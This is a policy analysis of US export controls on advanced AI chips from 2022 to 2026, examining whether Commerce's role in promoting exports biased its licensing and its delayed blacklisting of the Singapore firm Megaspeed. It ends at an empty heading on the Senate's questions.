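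Treasury has more experience than Commerce of tracing companies through their owners. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) borrowed this approach for its Affiliates Rule, which extended the controls on listed companies to others connected to them by ownership. Treasury's influence became more direct in November 2026, when BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. In this case the White House and Treasury took over Commerce's drafting power without any change in the law.

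Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also accused Commerce of delay. According to *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026), he said that Treasury, State, Defense and USTR had all wanted for months to restrict Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to Nvidia. If he is right, every department in the table favoured a stricter decision than Commerce made. But this is one case, and Bessent was defending his own department's position.

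Bessent has not always favoured stricter controls. A week later he said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). In August 2025 he had called the government's arrangements to share revenue from Nvidia's and AMD's exports a possible "beta test" for other deals, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Bessent* (2025), and said that Nvidia's H20 chips raised no national security issue. If the Treasury issued licences, it could come to see them as a source of income and so share industry's interest in larger sales, even without Commerce's duty to promote exports.

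The plan for USTR has the weakest connection to the complaint about the dual mandate. Gilman, a former Commerce official, asked the next conservative president to consider moving the ITA and unspecified parts of BIS there, together with the Export-Import Bank and other trade programmes. This would again have put promotion and at least some control in the same agency, one smaller than BIS. Gilman wanted much tighter controls on China, but approved of Commerce's role as the "voice of business" in the Cabinet. McCaul's committee used almost the same phrase for a role it wanted licensing officials to give up. Gilman thought drastic changes to the department were unlikely, and devoted most of the chapter to policies and procedures, including how departments vote on licences.

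A trade negotiator might also treat controls as concessions. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule less than two months after issuing it because of trade talks with China, and postponed it until 10 November 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*. Eight Democratic senators complained to President Trump that he had made export controls "a chip to bargain away", MeriTalk reported. Bessent had earlier denied any exchange of chip controls for Chinese rare earths, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China's Critical Minerals* (2025). Controls could therefore become part of a trade negotiation even while Commerce administered them. Moving them to USTR would make one official responsible for both the negotiation and the controls the other side wanted removed.

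### Since November 2026

Since Bessent criticized Commerce in November 2026, critics have asked the bureau to act more strictly, but no new call to move it to another department has surfaced. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Lutnick of failing to protect national security and demanded that the department enforce its controls. Later that month, many Republicans joined Democrats in supporting a bill to tighten controls on chips, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026).

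Restricting particular chips by law makes sense if the goal is quick results. Such a law could bind Commerce as soon as it took effect, whereas moving export control to the Defense Department would take time and leave Defense free to permit the same sales.

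## AI chips from 2022 to 2026: one department, opposite policies

Between 2022 and 2026 the government tightened its controls on AI chips for China, relaxed them and began to tighten them again. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stayed in Commerce throughout. The satellite and firearms transfers had changed both the department in charge and the law. Neither changed for chips, so the reversals must have had other causes. Commerce could still have had a constant bias towards sales that made both strict and lenient policies a little looser.

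| Date | Decision | Effect on sales to China | Commerce's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required for the most advanced AI chips | Tighter | Wrote the rule, with other departments and the National Security Council involved |
| October 2023 | Controls extended to slower chips made for China | Tighter | Wrote the rule and threatened further ones |
| April 2025 | Licence required for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter | Imposed the requirement |
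| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser | Defended the change in public |
| August 2025 | Government takes a share of H20 revenue | Looser, at a price | Followed terms that Trump had negotiated |
| December 2025 | H200 sales allowed | Looser | Worked out licence terms with State, then approved sales |
| November 2026 | Controls on remote use of chips abroad | Tighter | Issued a rule that Treasury and the National Security Council wrote |

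### Tighter controls under Biden

The White House set the aim of the October 2022 controls. Three weeks before BIS published them, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain key technologies, including advanced chips.

Commerce's leaders strongly supported the policy. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, called the new rules "sweeping, strategic, country-wide controls", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement Compliance Regulatory Efforts Reflect Expanded Role for BIS*. He argued that clear limits based on what a technology can do would last longer and work better than listing companies and reviewing licences one at a time. A bureau that mainly wanted to protect sales would probably have preferred case-by-case review, which would have let it keep approving sales.

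Nvidia responded to the limits by designing two slower chips for China, the A800 and H800. BIS put export controls on both in October 2023. That December, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo publicly warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip to get around a limit and it still let China develop AI, she would control it the very next day. Her department also promotes American exports, and her warning threatened the sales of Nvidia, one of the country's largest exporters.

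Even so, Nvidia kept selling to China through gaps in the rules. The A800 and H800 stayed legal for about a year. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit within the 2023 limits, and BIS did not restrict it before Biden left office, despite Raimondo's warning. The department's reluctance to lose sales could explain these gaps, but so could the difficulty of separating AI chips from chips for other uses, or officials' fear that a complete ban would speed up China's own chip industry.

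### Reversals under Trump

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS issued a rule limiting exports of AI chips to most of the world. In May, under President Trump, it announced that it would withdraw the rule, just before companies had to comply. The new administration had also tightened controls in April by halting sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, but it reversed that decision three months later, according to Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The halt took the form of a licence requirement, so the administration could end it without a new rule by assuring Nvidia that BIS would approve the applications.

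Trump told reporters in August 2025 that he had personally asked Nvidia for 20 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China, and that Jensen Huang, then the company's chief executive, had bargained him down to 15 per cent. AMD, a rival chipmaker, agreed to the same share for its own chip. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) forbids the government from charging a fee for considering a licence application, so the idea probably did not come from BIS's licensing staff.

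In December 2025 Trump approved sales to China of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, after heavy lobbying by Huang. Nvidia agreed to give the government 25 per cent of those sales, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). BIS carried out the decision in January 2026 by reviewing such licence applications case by case instead of refusing them by default.

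The bureau then approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to bureau records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 and that EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS under Trump, told the committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

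China's government turned out to limit shipments more tightly than the United States did. The first deliveries to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips under its American licences but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. By November H200s were piling up in Hong Kong, and Nvidia said it had stopped selling licensed chips of that generation to China. The 879,000 approvals therefore reflect what BIS was willing to allow and are a poor guide to how many chips China received.

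Commerce had followed the President up to this point, but two reports from November 2026 suggest that it carried out some of his decisions more energetically than others. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, in The Information, cites three people who said Kessler had pressed BIS staff in recent months to speed up H200 approvals. Two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve sales over other departments' objections. In May, August and November, Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted it, according to Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. A Commerce spokesperson denied part of that account and did not immediately comment on the rest.

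If both reports are right, Commerce hurried to carry out a decision to sell but delayed carrying out decisions to restrict. This is stronger evidence of a tilt towards exports than any approval rate, because it compares how the same officials treated opposite instructions from the same President. But the evidence relies on unnamed sources, some of whom may have worked for the departments that Commerce overruled. It is also not known how many H200 licences drew objections, or whether the objecting departments used their right to appeal.

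The President's policy was also unclear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Trump had made it "very clear" that China should receive no Nvidia chips "above H100s", Catalini and Rugaber reported. Yet the H200 is an improved version of the H100, and Trump had approved its sale to China eleven months earlier. BIS officials who kept approving H200 sales could cite that decision, even if Bessent understood the limit differently.

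In early December 2026, BIS could still license H200s for China, although Nvidia was no longer selling them there. The remote-access rule of mid-November had restricted chip sales to some data centres abroad (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

### The American AI Exports Program

Commerce's two roles overlap most clearly in its dealings with other countries. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which directs Commerce to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips to finished applications. Its stated aims are to extend the US lead in AI and to reduce other countries' dependence on technology from US adversaries. Commerce now often calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, and has renamed the programme American SI Exports.

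The International Trade Administration (ITA) runs it. The agency's head, William Kimmitt, signed the rules for the first round, the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Companies apply as a consortium, a team that can offer a package to foreign buyers on a continuing basis without having a particular buyer yet. The package must cover five layers:

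- chips, servers and other hardware
- systems for preparing data
- AI models
- security
- applications for uses such as health care or government administration

An American company must lead each consortium. Companies based in or controlled from China or other "countries of concern" cannot take part as members, subcontractors or local partners. At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should normally be American. The Secretary can make exceptions, and can allow a foreign company to supply the main hardware or the AI model in a package for its own country.

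ITA's new National AI Center receives the proposals. The Secretary of Commerce decides which ones serve the national interest after consulting State, Defense, Energy and the White House science office. There is no scoring formula and no limit on the number of packages. Approved packages go on what the Commerce Department calls a "menu" for American officials to offer to foreign buyers. ITA's commercial officers abroad and the State Department's ambassadors help make these offers, and a website connects American companies with "trusted foreign buyers", according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*.

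Companies had submitted 78 applications when the first round closed on 30 June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration (ITA)'s *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). David Fogel of the Commerce Department said in July that this was three times what officials had expected. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), which reported his remark, also said officials had warned that they had too few staff for the growing work of commercial diplomacy. ITA had planned to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete proposal, so the last decisions would have been due around mid-September.

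Commerce announced the first 33 consortia in mid-November. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM and the data company Snowflake, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). Commerce planned to start accepting proposals for specific foreign deals on 30 November, according to 财联社's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). A consortium formed for one deal needs to cover only the layers the buyer wants.

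### How a package reaches the licensing bureau

A company on the menu that finds a buyer for controlled chips must still apply to BIS for an export licence and go through the usual review by other departments. The review may be faster, though. ITA's rules offer "prioritized review processes for linked license applications", as far as the law and agency procedure allow. The law firm Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) lists expedited licence reviews among the programme's significant benefits.

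Priority could help applicants a great deal, because BIS reviews are slow and the bureau has too few staff. Unless it hires more people, moving these applications up the queue will delay others. Officials working to a promised priority also have less time to look into a doubtful buyer, though BIS won't necessarily check the favoured applications less carefully.

ITA also brings licensing into the sales process much earlier than usual. A consortium must list the products, destinations and uses that may need a licence, and describe how it will comply with the controls. This helps security because BIS can spot a problem before American officials recommend the package to a foreign government, and ITA can avoid promoting something that BIS would refuse. On the same application, though, the consortium states which kinds of federal support it would like, and the options include "export-control engagement"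 along with loans, loan guarantees and political risk insurance. Exporters may therefore see help with licensing as one more form of assistance from the department.

The main difficulty comes at the licensing stage, if BIS refuses a licence for a package that the Secretary of Commerce has found to serve the national interest and ITA's officers have promoted abroad. The Secretary then has to explain to a foreign government why the United States will not deliver what it advertised. The other departments may feel some of the same pressure to approve the sale, because the Secretary consulted them about the package. However, they will have considered it in general terms, often before anyone knew who the buyer would be, and a sale may be dangerous because of the buyer.

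Commerce is also making sales agreements directly with governments. In November 2026 it announced a partnership with Qatar that allows exports of chips worth tens of billions of dollars (Commerce Department, 2026).

Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil argue in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) that the government should use the programme as economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If Microsoft would have sold its services to a friendly country without help, official support wins the United States no extra influence, and the main effect may be a quicker licence. ITA's rules partly address this by treating a proposal as stronger when American support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and an adversary's. But Commerce may select packages for any foreign market, and because there is no limit on how many it can select,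 it has little need to reject those that would have succeeded without help.

Moving BIS to another department would not end the programme. The President could still order the Defense Department to give the same applications priority. But the official responsible for licences would no longer answer to the Commerce Secretary who had chosen the packages, so a refusal would be easier to issue and defend.

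### Lutnick's reasons for selling to China

In July 2025, when the administration was allowing H20 sales again, Lutnick told CNBC that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. He said the United States wanted to sell enough for Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. He also linked the decision to a trade deal over magnets made from Chinese rare earths, a link that Bessent later denied.

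Nvidia also made the argument about dependence. According to Caputo and Curi, Huang had largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips helps national security, because it keeps China reliant on the United States and discourages it from developing alternatives. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a similar case in 2025. Supporters add that every Nvidia chip a Chinese company buys takes a sale from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips.

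Critics say Lutnick was presenting an exporter's argument as security policy. They also object that China can use the chips to train AI for its armed forces, regardless of any dependence the sales create. The approval of the H200 in December 2025 made his position harder to defend, because that chip is only one generation behind Nvidia's main chips and well above the fourth-best chip he had discussed in his July interview.

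Later events have weakened the argument, which requires Chinese companies to keep buying American chips. Beijing held back imports of the H200, and by August 2026 domestic chips dominated the Chinese market, according to James. China was evidently willing to go without some American chips to build up its own industry. Supporters could reply that Beijing learned from earlier American controls not to rely on Nvidia, and that steady sales from the start might have kept China dependent. That is possible, but it is more a reason to regret the 2022 controls than to expect dependence now.

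In November 2026 Lutnick also reportedly warned Trump that acting against companies suspected of diverting chips would "start a trade war with China". But the Secretary of State and the US Trade Representative, who are responsible for diplomatic and trade relations, reportedly favoured acting.

Some critics ask whether Lutnick's ties to Chinese companies and friendship with Huang weakened the department's oversight, according to CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* (2026). If the friendship were the cause, the remedy would be a different Secretary. Reorganising the department would help only to the extent that Commerce Secretaries are more likely than other Cabinet members to come from business and spend time with exporters.

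### Signs of a harder line on industry

On 12 June 2026, Commerce also used export controls to make the American AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A commercial AI model reaches customers in many countries over the internet, so restricting its export can force a company to take it off the market. Commerce lifted the restrictions on the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

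During those 18 days ITA was still accepting proposals to sell packages of American AI, including models, to foreign buyers. The department's duty to promote AI exports did not stop it from blocking some. The episode is weaker evidence of the department's own preferences, because Commerce may have been carrying out a White House decision, as it did with the H200. Critics of the chip sales accuse Commerce of favouring Nvidia in particular, and the treatment of Anthropic does little to answer them, because a Secretary who treats one company harshly may still be generous to another.

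The shift from industry outreach to enforcement, which Powers described for the research centre CSIS, affects many more companies. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reported in September that penalties for violations were rising while government training and outreach had slowed. Congress was considering even higher fines.

The decline in outreach fits poorly with the theory that daily contact with companies makes licensing officers sympathetic to them. Contact fell while BIS was approving hundreds of thousands of chips for China, so the pressure for those approvals probably did not come through seminars and advice lines. Huang could take Nvidia's case to the President, but small manufacturers lack that access and rely on the bureau's guidance. Less outreach may therefore make BIS tougher on ordinary exporters without making it more independent of the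 largest ones. Part of the decline could also be due to the bureau's loss of staff rather than a new attitude.

### How much the department's location explains

Most of the large changes in chip policy began with the White House. Sullivan announced the aim behind the 2022 controls, and Trump approved sales of the H200 and bargained over the government's share of H20 revenue. If BIS had belonged to the Defense Department in December 2025, the Secretary of Defense could have argued against selling the H200 but would then have had to carry out the President's decision or resign.

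The people in charge of Commerce mattered as well. Raimondo and Estevez threatened to restrict chips that Nvidia had not yet designed, while Lutnick and Kessler, who succeeded them in the same posts and worked under the same law, reportedly overrode objections to selling an Nvidia chip. All four had a duty to promote exports, so that duty cannot explain the difference.

The choice of department to house BIS matters more after the President decides. Whoever controls BIS sets the pace of approvals, chooses how to answer other departments' objections and decides how soon to draft a restriction. In 2026 Commerce reportedly used this discretion to favour sales, both in approving H200s and in delaying action on diversion. Two examples under one Secretary are too few to separate the department's influence from Lutnick's. But other departments objected to some of the H200 licences, and several wanted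 to move faster on diversion, so another department in charge of BIS might well have acted differently under the same President.

Many of the H200s that BIS hurried to approve never reached mainland China because Beijing limited imports. The delay in acting on diversion may have done more harm than the hurried approvals, because it left open a route to chips that the United States had not agreed to sell to China at all.

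## Megaspeed and the dispute between Treasury and Commerce

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out computing power for training AI models. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as one of Nvidia's biggest chip customers. Commerce began investigating it in 2024 on suspicion of diverting restricted Nvidia chips to China, but did not put it on the Entity List until November 2026, ten days after the Treasury Secretary publicly blamed Commerce for the delay. Departments rarely air such disagreements, so this one gives outsiders a chance to ask whether the delay was caused by Commerce's interest in exports or by something that would also have slowed a bureau in another department.

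### The investigation and the listing

Commerce staff noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion and opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed's site with Singaporean law enforcement officers and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Commerce paused its own inquiry at Justice's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

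The investigators suspect that chips sold for use in Southeast Asia ended up in China. Rogelberg (2026), in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, relays a report by The Information that Megaspeed and a Malaysian subsidiary shipped at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China over two years. Singapore's government has confirmed that it investigated "potential false declarations" about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Megaspeed also rented Chinese customers remote access to machines in Southeast Asian data centres. The export controls generally did not cover this remote use before mid-November 2026.

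Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said there was "no evidence" of illicit shipments to China, and on 12 November 2026 it said it took its duties under American export law "extremely seriously" and would work with the US government, Catalini and Rugaber reported. The chief executive whom the agents interviewed left in August 2025, and the company has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). No criminal charges against Megaspeed had become public by late November 2026.

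The case became a political scandal that month. Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). Two days later Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, and within hours BIS filed the rule adding Megaspeed to the list, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

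The rule names seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Anyone sending them an item subject to the EAR now needs a licence, and BIS will presume that it should refuse. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies are diverting advanced chips or will do so. It did not have to prove that any diversion had happened, so it could act on much less evidence than prosecutors would need for a conviction.

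CNBC reported that one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted controlled chips and that it would use every legal means to protect its rights. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country did not want companies to use it as a "conduit" around American controls. Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, reported that the Singaporean and American investigations were continuing after the listing.

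### "Commerce has the pen"

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on CNBC on 13 November that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but that "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Asked why nothing had happened, he told viewers to ask Commerce about its "internal processes". Axios had reported that he confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over Megaspeed in the White House Situation Room after the midterm elections. Bessent would not discuss that meeting.

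His account seems surprising given the formal rules, which allow a majority of the End-User Review Committee to add a company to the list over Commerce's objection.

| Department or office | Vote on adding a company | Position on Megaspeed, according to Bessent |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Yes, and chairs the committee | Had charge of the listing and had not issued it |
| State | Yes | In favour |
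| Defense | Yes | In favour |
| Energy | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Treasury | Where appropriate | In favour |
| US Trade Representative | No | In favour |

State, Defense and Treasury had a majority, with three votes out of five, if Treasury took part. Without Treasury, State and Defense had only two votes out of four and needed Energy's as well. The Trade Representative's support mattered politically, but that office had no vote. Bessent's side probably could have won, but neither he nor Commerce said whether the committee had voted on Megaspeed before November.

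Even with majority support, the listing could have taken a long time, because the 30-day limit for a vote starts only when the Commerce chair circulates the proposal, and BIS has no deadline for publishing the listing after the vote. Bessent's remark about the pen best fits the publication step.

Evidence suggests that listings had stalled at that point. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the committee had approved listings for more than 100 Chinese companies, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, but that Commerce had not acted on them. *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026) gives a detailed account of that report in Chinese. Two unnamed sources said the companies approved for listing included makers of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and AI models. BIS did not answer directly, but said it used the Entity List and many other tools every day. Philip Luck,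 a researcher at CSIS, noted that the government had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than ten years. Faisal reported that the listing of Megaspeed and six other companies ended the gap.

The appeals process does not help a department that wins the vote and then waits for BIS to publish, because the department has no decision to appeal against. It has to complain to the White House. Someone apparently did, because Axios reported that Trump approved action against suspected diverters three times in 2026 while Commerce resisted. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy research centre, called the reported failure to carry out those orders a breakdown, according to Raw Story's *'Total breakdown'* (2026).

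### What Commerce, Trump and former officials replied

Commerce and Justice issued a joint statement on 17 November to correct what they called inaccurate reports. They gave the dates of the investigation and praised Commerce's "excellent work" under Lutnick. They added that under Trump prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling, and that Commerce's financial penalties had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden years. This answers the charge that Commerce ignored Megaspeed but not Bessent's charge, because the departments did not explain why the company was still not on the Entity List 17 months after agents had visited it.

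The day before, President Trump acknowledged the tension between the two departments and suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, ABC News reported. Trump said that relations with China were very good and that he understood "both sides of it". He was leaving that day for Asia, where he expected to meet the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, for the third time in 2026. His remark fits poorly with the Axios report. If he had clearly ordered Commerce to act three times, he might have been expected to say so, although he may have wanted to avoid criticising a Cabinet member in public.

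Former officials described a problem that went beyond one missing entry on a list. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), some of them spoke of "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick and alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling. On 3 December CBS published *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026). According to the excerpt in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), dozens of Commerce investigations into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China had almost stopped in 2025, and investigators were so frustrated by interference from Lutnick and others that they began passing cases to the FBI. "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official said. Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false",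 according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge* (2026).

The official figures do not settle this dispute. The 17 defendants are consistent with both accounts, because prosecutions could rise while Commerce's own work stalled if investigators did pass cases to the FBI. The joint statement counted penalties across all export control cases, so the total does not show how the department treated chip cases. A count of Commerce's open chip investigations at the start and end of 2025 would be a better test, but the department has not published one.

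The New York Times reported that Trump administration officials approached the software company Oracle about cancelling a $7 billion deal to lease chips to the Chinese company Tencent. Kessler, the head of BIS, objected on Lutnick's behalf because cancellation would halt the shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips, and Lutnick said he did not understand the rush, according to Rogelberg. If the account is accurate, Commerce's leaders counted the lost shipments as a reason not to cancel the deal, as critics of the dual mandate would expect. Commerce did not immediately comment.

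### The remote-access rule

Tencent's lease and Megaspeed's rental business both relied on a gap in the export controls that let Chinese companies remotely use chips they could not import. On 15 November, two days after Bessent's interview, the Bureau of Industry and Security released an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), to close much of that gap. The rule was due to be published and take effect on 19 November, followed by 60 days for comments.

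Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places. A data centre that has already received chips for other customers needs a licence before it begins serving such a company on a large scale. Those already doing so have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain one or face restrictions on future exports.

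BIS will decide these applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts, on the ground that they pose less danger. Chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must also check who owns or controls their customers.

A separate part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved, because chips are likely to be diverted from these countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. American companies can equip data centres in the five countries without this licence if they report what they send. BIS warned that governments that tolerate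 evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on chips.

The rule's data-centre requirement would have applied to Megaspeed because it had Chinese rental customers, and the country requirement would have applied to its purchases because of its locations in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. If the government had issued the rule in 2025, it might have caught the business earlier. It would not have stopped someone willing to falsify an export declaration, which is a matter for investigators.

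The rule also formally repealed the Biden administration's limits on AI chip exports to most of the world, 18 months after BIS announced it would withdraw them. Exporters had little reason to mind the delay, because BIS was not enforcing the limits. The delay is a useful comparison for Megaspeed because it shows that BIS could also be slow to publish a change that industry wanted.

In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's staff for foreign and defence policy. Agencies often draft rules together, but a bureau seldom announces that others wrote a rule it is issuing. Commerce did not explain the wording. It may have meant to give credit, or to make clear that it was not responsible for a rule its leaders disliked.

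Whatever the motive, the statement weakens Bessent's complaint. If Treasury and the White House could take over a long and technical regulation, they could presumably also have drafted the few lines needed to list Megaspeed. They had not done so by 13 November, which suggests that either nobody close to Trump had pushed hard enough for the listing or he had not made up his mind.

Treasury and the National Security Council took over drafting the rule, but BIS will still administer it. BIS officials are the contacts for questions, and the bureau will receive the licence applications and judge what counts as a significant amount of computing power in particular cases. If Commerce's leaders favour chip sales, they can still approve most of the applications, subject to the other departments' right to object. Officials outside Commerce were also careful to protect American business, since their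 text included the exemption for American companies in the five risky countries.

### Why the listing took so long

The criminal investigation is the most respectable explanation for the delay in listing Megaspeed. Publishing suspicions can alert a target, and prosecutors often ask regulators to wait. The investigation explains the pause in Commerce's inquiry well. But Megaspeed had known since June 2025 that American agents were interested in it, because they had interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia had stopped selling to it. BIS also listed the company in November 2026, while the criminal investigation was still open. The joint statement did not say that Justice had asked for a delay, although that would have been a simple answer to Bessent.

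Lack of staff is also a weak explanation for this delay. The bureau had lost about a fifth of its workforce, and Kessler insisted on examining nearly every licence application himself, according to Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth*. Both would slow complicated rules and licences, but adding seven companies to an existing list takes far less work, and BIS did it ten days after Bessent's interview. Kessler's management may matter more than staff numbers, since a listing could wait for his review however many officials had prepared it.

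Commerce's interest in exports explains only some of the evidence, since a department that simply wanted sales would have issued licences quickly. In August 2025 Nvidia was still waiting for permission to sell its H20 chip to China, weeks after the government had assured it that licences would come, and one official called the backlog of applications the longest in more than three decades, according to Marine Link. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reported that tens of thousands of applications were stuck. The delays hurt exporters as well as those who wanted stricter controls.

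By 2026, American companies also had little to lose in direct sales from a Megaspeed listing, if Nvidia kept to its decision of June 2025. A listing would also have applied to other suppliers and resellers, and it would have embarrassed Nvidia, which still named Megaspeed as a partner in its directory when the listing came. Concern for Nvidia's reputation, or for its wider market in Southeast Asia, may therefore have been a factor. But these motives are narrower than a general duty to promote exports, and the evidence for them is thin. The Oracle episode is better evidence of a sales motive than anything known about the Megaspeed listing.

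The truce with China explains more, because it accounts for the whole gap in Entity List additions from October 2025, including the failure to list the hundred or so companies that the committee had reportedly approved. One of Reuters' sources said that Kessler had tried since late 2025 not to list Chinese companies, to avoid worsening trade tensions. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) likewise attributes the decision to hold off to the administration's wish to avoid friction with Beijing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) also prolonged the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027. Commerce might have followed the same policy even if it had no role in promoting exports.

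But if State and the Trade Representative thought the truce could survive a Megaspeed listing, the truce alone doesn't explain why Commerce was more cautious than they were. Megaspeed is also Singaporean, so listing it was less provocative than listing DeepSeek. The government eventually listed Megaspeed, together with an Alibaba subsidiary, while the truce was still in place.

Besides warning of a trade war, Secretary Lutnick insisted on discussing China's access to chips with Trump himself, the Times reported. He may have sincerely judged the risk to the truce to be greater than his colleagues did. He may have been protecting Nvidia, as some senators suspect, or he may have wanted to control the decision himself. Most of the testimony comes from unnamed officials and a rival in the Cabinet, so it would be unfair to assume the worst of these motives.

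The most likely explanation combines the last two. The truce led to a general freeze on listings, which Trump at least tolerated, and Lutnick and Kessler kept to it even though other departments had come to think it no longer made sense in this case. Commerce's duty to promote exports may have made them more willing to keep to it, but nothing in the case shows that it was the main cause. Their control of the last step before publication mattered more. A Secretary of Defense who ran the bureau and feared a break with China could have used that control the same way.

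### The Senate's questions

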